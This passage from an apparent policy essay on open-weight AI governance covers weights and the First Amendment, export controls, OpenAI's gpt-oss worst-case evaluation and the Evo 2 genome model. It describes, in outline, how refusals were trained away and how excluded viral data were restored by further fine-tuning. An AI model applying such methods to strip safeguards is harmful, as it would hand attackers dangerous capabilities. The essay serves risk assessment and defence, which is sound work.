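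Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he needed a licence to export one of them in electronic form, but not to export the printed chapter containing the same code. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may still have good reasons to regulate what code does.

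Neither case gives the start-up a secure precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the Bernstein decision to rehear the case, but never reheard it because the government relaxed its encryption rules in early 2000. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the lower court to consider the new rules. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

### Whether weights are speech

A cryptographer could understand Bernstein's Snuffle source code by reading it, but people don't write model weights line by line and can't learn an idea by reading a few billion of them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, makes a similar distinction, arguing that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes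 that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

The word "mainly" matters because Snuffle was also a set of instructions for a machine, and the judges protected it anyway. Researchers do learn from weights by running experiments on them and tracing how a model arrives at an answer. A scientist who publishes a small model so that colleagues can check a finding is communicating something, though perhaps in the way a biologist does by sending a colleague a strain of bacteria.

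An article in Lawfare goes further, arguing that large language models are themselves a form of "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, which would give them the strongest constitutional protection. But a file built from other people's speech does not necessarily express anything its publisher wants to say. Another Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, observes that ChatGPT may name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees, so the answer is hard to see as a message from one person to another. It still accepts that weights and outputs may have some First Amendment protection.

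Weights therefore seem to fail the test that source code passed, at least in the ordinary case where a company releases a large model as a product. A court might treat posting them as conduct with some expressive content. The government would then have to show that its restriction served an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and didn't burden speech much more than necessary. Preventing cyberattacks would probably qualify as such an interest, but stopping every foreign national from using a model because of one narrow jailbreak would be harder to defend as a measured response.

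Comparing weights to object code may help a developer avoid the deemed export rule, but it also makes the weights look even less like the readable source code in Bernstein.

The start-up's training code and technical paper have a stronger claim to protection than the weights because they are speech in the sense the two courts meant. An order that blocked only the weights would therefore be easier to defend than one that blocked the whole repository. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The June letter would be a poor template for such a system because it came with no published standard and no deadline for a decision.

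### Where controls could still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Joe Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right "chokepoints". According to Just Security, Khawam was a State Department lawyer for more than a decade, and his work included advising on export controls.

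The most obvious place to control a model is at the developer before publication, when one company holds all the copies. Another option is to restrict computing power. Anyone can download a very large model, but running it for thousands of users or training it further takes a lot of advanced chips, which are physical goods that customs officers can stop. The 2025 rule tried to control both chips and weights. Chip controls have gaps too, and McGuire's interview covers a loophole for the overseas subsidiaries of foreign companies. Chip controls would also do little about a small model that runs on a laptop.

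The strongest objection is that American controls don't bind the Chinese laboratories that publish many of the best open models. National Law Review notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an open licence in mid-June, around the time of the order against Anthropic. The Commerce Department's AI testers judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. If the US government blocked a similar American model, a foreign attacker could download the Chinese one instead, and so could a hospital or university that had wanted the American one. An article in Just Security predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China down.

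The objection is less convincing when the American model is clearly ahead. In May 2026 the same government testers put one leading Chinese open model about eight months behind the frontier, and in July they found GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. Blocking the release of a frontier American model might therefore delay attackers by about half a year, which is enough time to fix a lot of software. But most American open-weight models are not at the frontier, and controlling one would not delay attackers if a Chinese model could already do the same things.

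## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing what a hostile user could train a model to do

Before publishing a model, a developer can try to find out whether it would give attackers abilities they couldn't get from what is already available to download. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. No law required the test. OpenAI judged the results against its own Preparedness Framework, which sets out which abilities the company treats as dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

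The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters, most of which OpenAI compressed so that the model fits on a single data-centre chip. It uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token, so OpenAI would have had to train it on more than 3,000 trillion tokens to reach the 2025 export rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the actual amount only as "trillions of tokens". Even without its exemption for open weights, the rule would almost certainly not have covered gpt-oss, so OpenAI had to judge the danger by testing the model.

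### Why testing the shipped model isn't enough

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests. Its study of the model, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), criticises earlier open-weight releases for estimating harm from how often their models refused unsafe prompts. A refusal rate describes the model as released, but an attacker can train it further to change how it responds.

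Testing only the shipped version of a model can miss what a competent attacker could train it to do. One of the study's tests consists of written questions about the five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release. The shipped gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the refusals away and gave the model some practice in biology, it scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20 per cent.

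In malicious fine-tuning, a developer trains a private copy of its model to be as dangerous as possible, measures the result, and uses the score to decide whether to release the original. OpenAI argues that tests of an open-weight model should cover the reasonable range of ways a malicious user could modify it.

### The simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who is good at machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing. The attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one a good deal further. OpenAI played the attacker, using its own reinforcement learning system to train a nearly finished copy of the larger gpt-oss model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts.

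OpenAI began by rewarding the copy for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the copy kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained specialised versions for the two domains where they thought an attacker could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability.

OpenAI trained the biology version on specialist material with a web browser, and gave it extra training in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, its weakest area. It trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program or file to find hidden text. This version had a browser and a terminal with standard security tools, but OpenAI blocked websites that published the solutions. OpenAI kept the hardest challenges, which it classes as professional level, for the final test.

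Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research. It didn't train a specialised version of gpt-oss to test this, because it judged the model to be far from the danger level and thought a little more training would hardly improve its ability. OpenAI never released the copies it did fine-tune, and it described their training only in outline to avoid showing attackers how to repeat it.

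### The "High" threshold

Under the framework, a model has "High" capability if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without the model. In cybersecurity, OpenAI worried mostly about advanced attackers using AI to operate on a much larger scale.

OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both domains, so if a well-funded attacker couldn't train gpt-oss to be more capable than o3, gpt-oss should be below High too. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that answers harmful biology questions, to represent what someone might get out of o3 by tricking it.

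OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese developers, to assess marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could do very little about gpt-oss after publishing it.

### The results

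The table combines results for the fine-tuned versions from Wallace and colleagues and from the OpenAI model card. The scores are for models available in August 2025.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models | Compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge (multiple choice) | Within about one point | About level with Kimi K2 | Above a strong individual expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
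| Written questions on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three | Above the baseline of about 20% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published laboratory procedures) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below the median expert (42%) |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | Lower | Clearly higher | Below a strong individual expert (36.4%) |
| SecureBio's four biology tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, with the other two untested | No overall figure |
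| Professional hacking challenges | 3 points lower | No comparison | No measured baseline |

Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, while the model card puts o3 ahead. This may be because the paper's results come from a slightly earlier version than the final release used for the model card.

Fine-tuning greatly improved the biology scores but had little effect on hacking. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In the hacking challenges, the shipped model had never refused, and browsing gave useful information in only 4 per cent of attempts. The model mostly failed through ordinary mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

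OpenAI also tested the models on five cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an attacker has to link several steps. No model completed any of them unaided. The paper implies that some succeeded with hints, but the model card reports that none did, even with hints.

For the professional challenges, OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 tries. Allowing more tries raises the score, so the researchers estimated by how much with the formula

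pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here k is the number of tries, p is the chance of success on one try, and α (alpha) measures how much the tries differ from each other. If α is 1, the tries are independent, and a model with a 5 per cent chance per try succeeds at least once in 12 tries about 46 per cent of the time. If α is 0.5, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes, the figure is only 16 per cent. When the researchers fitted the formula to gpt-oss, they estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to score 75 per cent. An attacker searching public source code on his own computer could make that many tries, but somebody trying 367 times to break into a live network would probably be noticed.

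### Close to o3 but adding little

On the tacit knowledge test, releasing gpt-oss would add little, because Kimi K2 scored about the same and anyone could already download it. A reviewer can estimate what a release adds on a given test by subtracting the best public model's score from the new model's score. Comparing the new model with o3 helps with a separate question, whether the model is dangerous at all. gpt-oss scored within about a point of o3, and publishing it would give everyone a model that close to o3 on this test without the monitoring that OpenAI applies to o3.

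Gpt-oss was clearly better than the other open models on TroubleshootingBench, even without malicious fine-tuning, and the lead of 3 to 5 points over DeepSeek R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests is small but real. OpenAI therefore accepted that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, but concluded that it would not significantly advance what open models could do.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the Chinese models to be dangerous and mostly ran them without a browser, so their worst-case scores would probably have been higher than the scores it measured.

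The verdict also depended on the release date. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies the risks of biotechnology, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with its fine-tuned model. The marginal risk would have been higher if OpenAI had released the same weights a few weeks earlier.

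For cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, its own closed model, so the evidence that gpt-oss added little to what was already public covers only biology. On hacking, OpenAI relied on the simpler argument that the model wasn't very good at it.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain, even after fine-tuning. The company then published the weights.

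### What the outside reviewers recommended

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The reviewers saw a draft of the paper, private details of the training data, and results from an earlier trial on the closed model o4-mini. They also had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they labelled urgent. It added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures and created TroubleshootingBench from procedures that scientists had used themselves but that weren't online. It also replaced an outdated virology test, reported refusals separately from other failures and stated more clearly what resources it assumed the attacker had.

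OpenAI declined three of the urgent recommendations and gave its reasons:

- One was to let the model choose the best of several attempts on every test. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the decision because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test provided the same warning signal and that removing it would leave a major gap.
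- The last was to estimate how far open models could fill in where closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its mostly harmless test questions, so the calculation would reveal little about malicious requests.

METR submitted 17 of the 22 recommendations. According to METR (2025), OpenAI fully implemented five of METR's six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't share them or explain how it set them.

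METR's review did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft paper and the published one, though it says its conclusions stayed the same. METR's findings are therefore decent evidence that OpenAI ran the fine-tuning competently, but they are not an endorsement of the release.

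### How reliable is o3 as a yardstick?

Performing worse than o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI was right to put o3 below High. METR points out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The classification therefore depended heavily on ProtocolQA, a 108-question test that a reviewer wanted to drop. TroubleshootingBench later gave the classification some support, because o3 scored below the experts on that test too.

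Whether a model beats the experts also depends on the baseline. On tacit knowledge, every model beat the 63 per cent that a strong individual expert would score, but none reached the 80 per cent that experts got by taking their most common answer. Outsiders can't tell which baseline OpenAI uses in its decision, so they can't check whether gpt-oss or o3 passed the company's own test.

### Was the simulated attacker strong enough?

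In one respect, the attacker was probably stronger than any real one, because few criminals have access to OpenAI's training system. But the researchers had fairly little specialist data, and their hacking examples included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, although other studies found that splitting a task among several cooperating copies of a model improves hacking performance. They also didn't continue the model's basic training on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out.

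The study did not consider richer actors. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate reasons and then publishes the improved weights. An attacker could download that model without needing the million dollars or the skill to do the retraining.

The High threshold for biology concerns what novices could do with a model, while the attacker in the study was a well-funded technical team. One skilled group can train the model and post it for any number of novices to use. But a test of the trained model still has to show what a novice could do with it, and OpenAI's tests included no novices.

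Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave such assumptions vague or unstated, and that they should specify an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. By that standard, OpenAI was fairly clear about skill and money but said much less about how long the attacker had or whether anyone involved had a laboratory.

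### Written tests as stand-ins for real harm

Most of OpenAI's biology tests consist of harmless questions about skills that a weapon-maker would also need. A person can get an excellent written answer and still contaminate every sample, so a high score may overstate the danger. A low score may understate it, because the tests don't measure how much a patient user could gain from asking the model for help every day for months. An experiment with novices in a real laboratory would be better evidence, but it would cost more and take longer.

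Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic admitted it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Because the model is closed, Anthropic could at least keep monitoring how people used it.

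OpenAI's tests also left out the benefits of open models to defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

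### Better tools, and many small steps

OpenAI describes the hacking scores for gpt-oss as probable lower bounds, since better tools or methods could raise them substantially. The software people use to run the model will keep changing, even though the weights won't. If someone finds a much better method in 2027, OpenAI can test gpt-oss again, but it can't withdraw the model.

Judging each release by its marginal risk also allows the total risk to grow. If each new open model scores three points above the best one already public, each developer can reasonably call that a small step. But after ten releases, the best public model scores thirty points higher, and nobody has decided whether the total increase is acceptable. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well. That requires a fixed limit, so the decision again depends on thresholds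 that OpenAI hasn't published.

### A developer judging its own release

OpenAI chose the attacker, the tests, the threshold and the reviewers, and its own advisory group made the final assessment. The company also stood to gain from a popular release. In its favour, it published the method, admitted that the model might add some biological risk and explained why it declined three urgent recommendations.

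The narrower conclusion, that gpt-oss added little in biology to what people could already get from open models in August 2025, seems well supported. Other researchers could download the same models and check most of it. The claim that gpt-oss was below High is weaker because it depends on criteria that outsiders haven't seen.

### Comparable tests since August 2025

Both sets of comparison models are now out of date. According to Zhang, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open model from December 2025, beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests, and Kimi K2.5 led at searching and browsing when it came out in January 2026. A developer releasing a model today would need much stronger baselines. The failures on the cyber ranges also don't show how current models would perform. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

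OpenAI hoped that other developers would copy its method. By June 2026 many large AI companies had committed to testing for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, but Zhang found that the details varied greatly. Zhang's example of a developer testing how well an open model resists tampering before release is still OpenAI. A developer can promise to test for misuse without fine-tuning the model as an attacker would. To compare two developers' results, a reader first needs to know whether each tested the shipped model, a version with its refusals removed or a version trained to do harm.

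### Safeguards meant to survive further training

OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals with only mild adjustments to its training settings. Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to make this much harder. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attacks achieve little but the model stays useful. If such a safeguard worked, malicious fine-tuning before release would test both the model's capabilities and the safeguard's strength. The safeguard might also hinder honest users, since a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker may want to train the model on much of the same biology.

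These safeguards are hard to test. Qi et al. (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found through several case studies that evaluations can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. A developer can only try the attacks it thinks of, and a safeguard that withstands a thousand steps of training on one dataset may fail on another. Qi et al. recommend that developers limit their claims to a precisely defined attacker they have rigorously tested against. Their paper predates gpt-oss, but in June 2026 Zhang still described motivated attackers as able to fine-tune away a model's safety behaviour, and reported that no single safeguard had proved sufficient.

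Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to recover. OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss by filtering hazardous biology text and roughly halving its use of several biology datasets. It found no noticeable loss of biological ability compared with o4-mini, which hadn't had the same reduction. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the filtering had brought no easy gains in safety, but that attackers might not gain much by restoring the biology data.

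## Evo 2: leaving dangerous data out of an open biology model

OpenAI removed some hazardous biology text from gpt-oss's training data and saw little benefit. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, left out much more data when it built Evo 2, an AI model of DNA. Arc and its partners, including Stanford University and NVIDIA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They then published the weights, code and training data for anyone to download.

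Evo 2's developers chose to leave the dangerous data out, though no law required it. They were following their own policy, which they aligned with a set of voluntary commitments called Responsible AI x Biodesign.

### What a genome language model learns

DNA is a chain of four chemical units, usually written A, C, G and T. A genome language model treats the chain as text and learns to predict the next letter. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters, according to *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, which Brixi, Durrant and colleagues posted in February 2025. *Nature* published the journal version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, in March 2026. The developers estimate that training took 2.25 × 10^24 operations, which is about 2 per cent of the threshold in the 2025 export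 rule.

The model can learn which letters form a gene without being told, because evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so the sequences found in living things mostly work. If changing a letter makes a sequence much less probable according to the model, the change is probably harmful. Brixi and colleagues tested this on BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. A classifier they built on top of Evo 2 ranked a harmful variant above a harmless one about 95 per cent of the time.

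Evo 2 can also generate DNA. Given the first part of a small bacterium's genome, it produced sequences about as long as the whole genome. Nearly 70 per cent of the genes in these sequences resembled known protein families, compared with 18 per cent for the earlier Evo 1.

The same skills, applied to human viruses, might help somebody predict which mutations would let a virus escape immunity, or design a new virus. Scientists have already designed viruses that infect bacteria, called bacteriophages. Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times in August that Arc scientists had used AI to design entirely new ones, which infected bacteria in the laboratory.

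### What Arc left out

Brixi and colleagues wanted to make sure that a model anyone could download didn't spread the ability to manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease. They kept bacteriophages in the training data and excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, as they had for Evo 1.

The Evo 2 paper only briefly describes how the team left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. It says the viral sequences carried over from Evo 1's dataset exclude them, but it describes no separate virus filter for the metagenomes, which are 854 billion letters of DNA from mixed samples such as seawater and animal guts. These samples can contain many kinds of virus, so some that the team meant to exclude may still be in the training data. Because the data are public, outsiders can at least search them, which they can't do with gpt-oss's training data.

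The developers tested the gap by measuring perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a sequence:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of letters and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the letter that came next. A model that always predicts correctly with complete confidence scores 1, and one that gives all four letters equal odds scores 4. Evo 2 had higher perplexity on viruses from the federal list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins than on harmless viruses and bacteriophages. In a later study, its median perplexity on viruses that infect humans was 3.84, barely better than guessing.

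Brixi and colleagues also compared Evo 2's predictions with 18 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins from human viruses, including influenza, HIV and SARS-CoV-2. They found no correlation, but on bacterial and human proteins Evo 2 was competitive with the best protein models of its type. When they gave Evo 2 part of a viral protein and asked it to complete the rest, the results were about as accurate as random sequences.

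The paper claims that leaving out the dangerous data effectively prevents Evo 2 from generating human viruses, but warns in its discussion that further training for a specific task "may circumvent this risk mitigation measure". The warning is more accurate because the developers tested only the model as released.

### Putting the viruses back

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) further trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans, keeping back 12 others for testing. They also trained a control copy on bacteriophages, to see whether extra viral data of any kind would have the same effect. They withheld their code and some details of the method so that the study wouldn't help an attacker.

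The table shows the median perplexities, with the average probability each copy gave to the correct letter in brackets.

| Version of Evo 2 | 110 viruses used for further training | 12 viruses kept back |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 3.84 (26%) | 3.83 (26%) |
| Trained further on bacteriophages | 3.73 (27%) | 3.73 (27%) |
| Trained further on human viruses | 2.16 (46%) | 3.55 (28%) |

The copy trained on human viruses became much better at predicting the viruses it had seen but only slightly better at predicting new ones. On the 12 new viruses, its advantage over the bacteriophage copy was not statistically significant. Much of what it learned may therefore have been memorisation.

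Black and colleagues also tested whether each copy could pick out mutations that help SARS-CoV-2 escape antibodies. None of the copies had been trained on that virus. The one trained on human viruses ranked an escape mutation above another mutation 59 per cent of the time, while the other two did no better than chance (50 per cent). EVEscape, a tool built for this task, did so 80 per cent of the time. Anyone who wanted to predict escape mutations would do much better with EVEscape, so the marginal risk from the retrained Evo 2 looks small for this task.

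Black and colleagues state in their discussion that further training can get around the exclusion. In their abstract they write only that it "might", which fits these numbers better. But they had to limit the model to 4,096 letters at a time instead of a million, which may have held it back. They also didn't test whether it could write viral DNA. The study isn't fully independent of Arc, since two of its six authors, Jaspreet Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, had worked on Evo 2's own safety investigation.

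*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports a stronger result. The researchers trained the same version of Evo 2 on a small set of viruses related to their target virus. After less than an hour of training on a single data-centre chip, the model could predict the target virus about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data.

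The two results are compatible. The Princeton researchers tested the model on a virus after training it on that virus's close relatives, while Black and colleagues spread both their training and test viruses across many families. The exclusion is probably easy to undo for a virus with well-known relatives and harder for an unfamiliar one.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) sets out a broader test that covers the effects of mutations and the severity of the disease a virus causes. The test examines the model's internal calculations as well as its outputs, before and after further training. Checking the internal calculations is sensible for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads the weights can search those calculations for information that the outputs don't reveal.

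Neither result shows that Evo 2 could design a working human virus, which takes far more than better letter prediction. But Black and colleagues point out that an attacker can tolerate more failures than a drug developer can. A model that usually outputs nonsense but occasionally produces a viable and very unusual virus might be more dangerous than one with better average scores, and perplexity wouldn't reveal this.

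Defenders of exclusion point to its effect on the released model. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, the page for an interview with Pannu, argues that leaving out key datasets dramatically reduced performance on dangerous tasks while preserving the desirable abilities. This fairly describes Evo 2 as released but doesn't answer the objection about further training, which Pannu helped to raise. She and others now want to control access to the data as well.

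### Which data to keep back

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had already given the Energy Department similar advice in November 2024, when the department was planning an AI programme called FASST. Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero (2024), in *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science*, recommended sharing most biological data openly and restricting only "highly sensitive biological data". Such data must both concern a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or could be modified to cause one, and reveal something hazardous, such as how the pathogen spreads, causes disease or evades immunity and medicines.

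The centre advised the department to let researchers with a legitimate need apply for access to such data, rather than release it openly. It also advised against publishing the weights or code of any model that somebody could fine-tune into a pandemic-level threat. A developer following that advice would have to try the fine-tuning before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The department hasn't published the criteria for its Genesis Open Models gates, so outsiders can't tell whether it took the advice.

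*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). Their names resemble those of the safety levels for biology laboratories, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
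| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with activity logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or avoid detection | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
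| BDL-4 | What could make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural forms | Advance screening, in a secure research environment |

The Cognitive Revolution estimates that the restrictions would cover about 1 per cent of biological data. Evo 2's exclusion is stricter than the proposal in one respect. It removes even BDL-1 data completely, while Bloomfield and colleagues would let approved developers train on them.

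In a secure research environment, researchers send their code to the data and take away only results that somebody has checked. Bloomfield and colleagues would also forbid researchers to take out the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. Such a model could never be released with open weights, much like the models that NIH restricts because they were trained on its controlled human genomes. But the proposal might make other models safer to release, because attackers couldn't get the data they need to train them further.

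Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules for all scientists, including those without federal funding. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to an independent body. The proposal cites as a warning NIH's genetic data committees, which can take months to decide and give applicants little chance to appeal. If Congress is slow to act, NIH could issue its own rules first.

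Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed "a framework", which may overstate support for the five levels. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the researchers endorsed data controls in general, at a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The five levels are a proposal for how to design those controls. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) made the wider case in *Science*.

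Developers could also restrict access to the finished model. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that developers match access to each tool's risk. It also asks funders to provide cheap or free computing to developers who host their models this way. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats the NTI plan and the data levels as complementary. As with other hosted models, outside researchers would lose much of the freedom that made Evo 2 useful.

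### The cost to virus research

Some of the people who most need a good model of human viruses are researchers working to stop those viruses. Black and colleagues acknowledge that limiting a model's knowledge of viruses could slow vaccine design, especially during an epidemic. On *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests for viral genetics, the largest Evo 2 generated short viral genes and scored about 27 per cent on matching natural sequences, compared with about 25 per cent expected from random letters. The score alone doesn't show how much of this weakness comes from the missing data and how much from the difficulty of the task.

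*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the data levels would have worked early in the COVID-19 outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. This would help once officials recognised the outbreak, but sharing data may be most useful before then. Researchers might also need restricted data on the new virus's relatives, which the exception doesn't clearly cover.

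Evo 2 has no such exception built in. In an outbreak, vaccine researchers would have to train it on the new virus themselves. The Princeton result suggests that this could be quick if related genomes were available, so the weakness that worries security experts could also help vaccine researchers.

### Drawing the boundary

Sorting viruses by host is simple, but it's an imprecise way to exclude dangerous ones. It removes plant viruses that could never infect a person. It also removes AAV2, a virus that researchers have adapted to deliver gene therapies and that appears in one of the 18 datasets Arc used to test Evo 2. The paper describes no similar exclusion for bacteria that cause disease. Even removing every viral genome would leave some viral material in the data, because animal genomes contain the remains of ancient viruses.

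The data levels correspond more closely to the danger but are harder to apply. Two laboratories could disagree about whether an experiment reveals how a virus spreads or only how one of its proteins works. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that their definitions still need specific lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Jaime Yassif of NTI considers it an open question whether controls should cover only human pathogens or much more.

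Bloomfield and colleagues also assume, perhaps wrongly, that the most dangerous abilities will depend on functional data, meaning laboratory measurements of what a virus or its parts do. They concede that some models can already predict from a virus's sequence alone how well it survives. If future models can learn enough from sequences, restricting functional data will achieve much less.

Moreover, the rules would apply only to newly created data, so they wouldn't have prevented Black and colleagues' experiment, which used viral genomes from public sources. Withdrawing old data would probably be futile because copies are everywhere. Controlling new data could still do some good, because good biological data are hard to find. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarises a National Academies report, notes that high-quality datasets are scarce outside a few areas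 such as protein sequences and structures.

### Exclusion or a later check

Leaving data out before training works best when reviewers can easily recognise the dangerous material and the model can't learn the same ability from the remaining data. Evo 2 meets both conditions fairly well, since scientists usually know what a virus infects and the released model performed close to chance on the excluded viruses. Exclusion is harder with a general language model like gpt-oss, because hazardous biology is mixed in with textbooks and papers that honest users need.

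Excluding dangerous data before training also helps a developer avoid spending its computing budget on a model that later testing shows it can't safely publish. Making the finished model unlearn the material or refuse requests would be an unreliable fix.

A developer that excludes data should still test the finished model, including by training a private copy on some of the excluded data. If public data restore the ability within an hour, as the Princeton researchers found, the exclusion will stop careless users but not a determined attacker. Exclusion protects much better when the missing data are unpublished laboratory measurements, because an attacker would have to steal them or repeat the experiments.

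## Meta's framework and the open-weight risk framework of November 2026

Developers still have to decide whether the evidence from tests and data filtering justifies publishing a model's weights. Meta has had a written company policy for this decision since February 2025. In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, published a voluntary recommendation that any open-weight developer could adopt. Zhang notes that California's SB 53 makes developers of the most advanced models disclose how they manage risk, but governments have mostly left the technical details to the companies.

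### Meta's 2025 rule

Meta's first version, the Frontier AI Framework of 3 February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In its announcement, Meta said it starts with the catastrophes it wants to prevent, works out how somebody might use a model to cause them, and judges how much a particular model would help.

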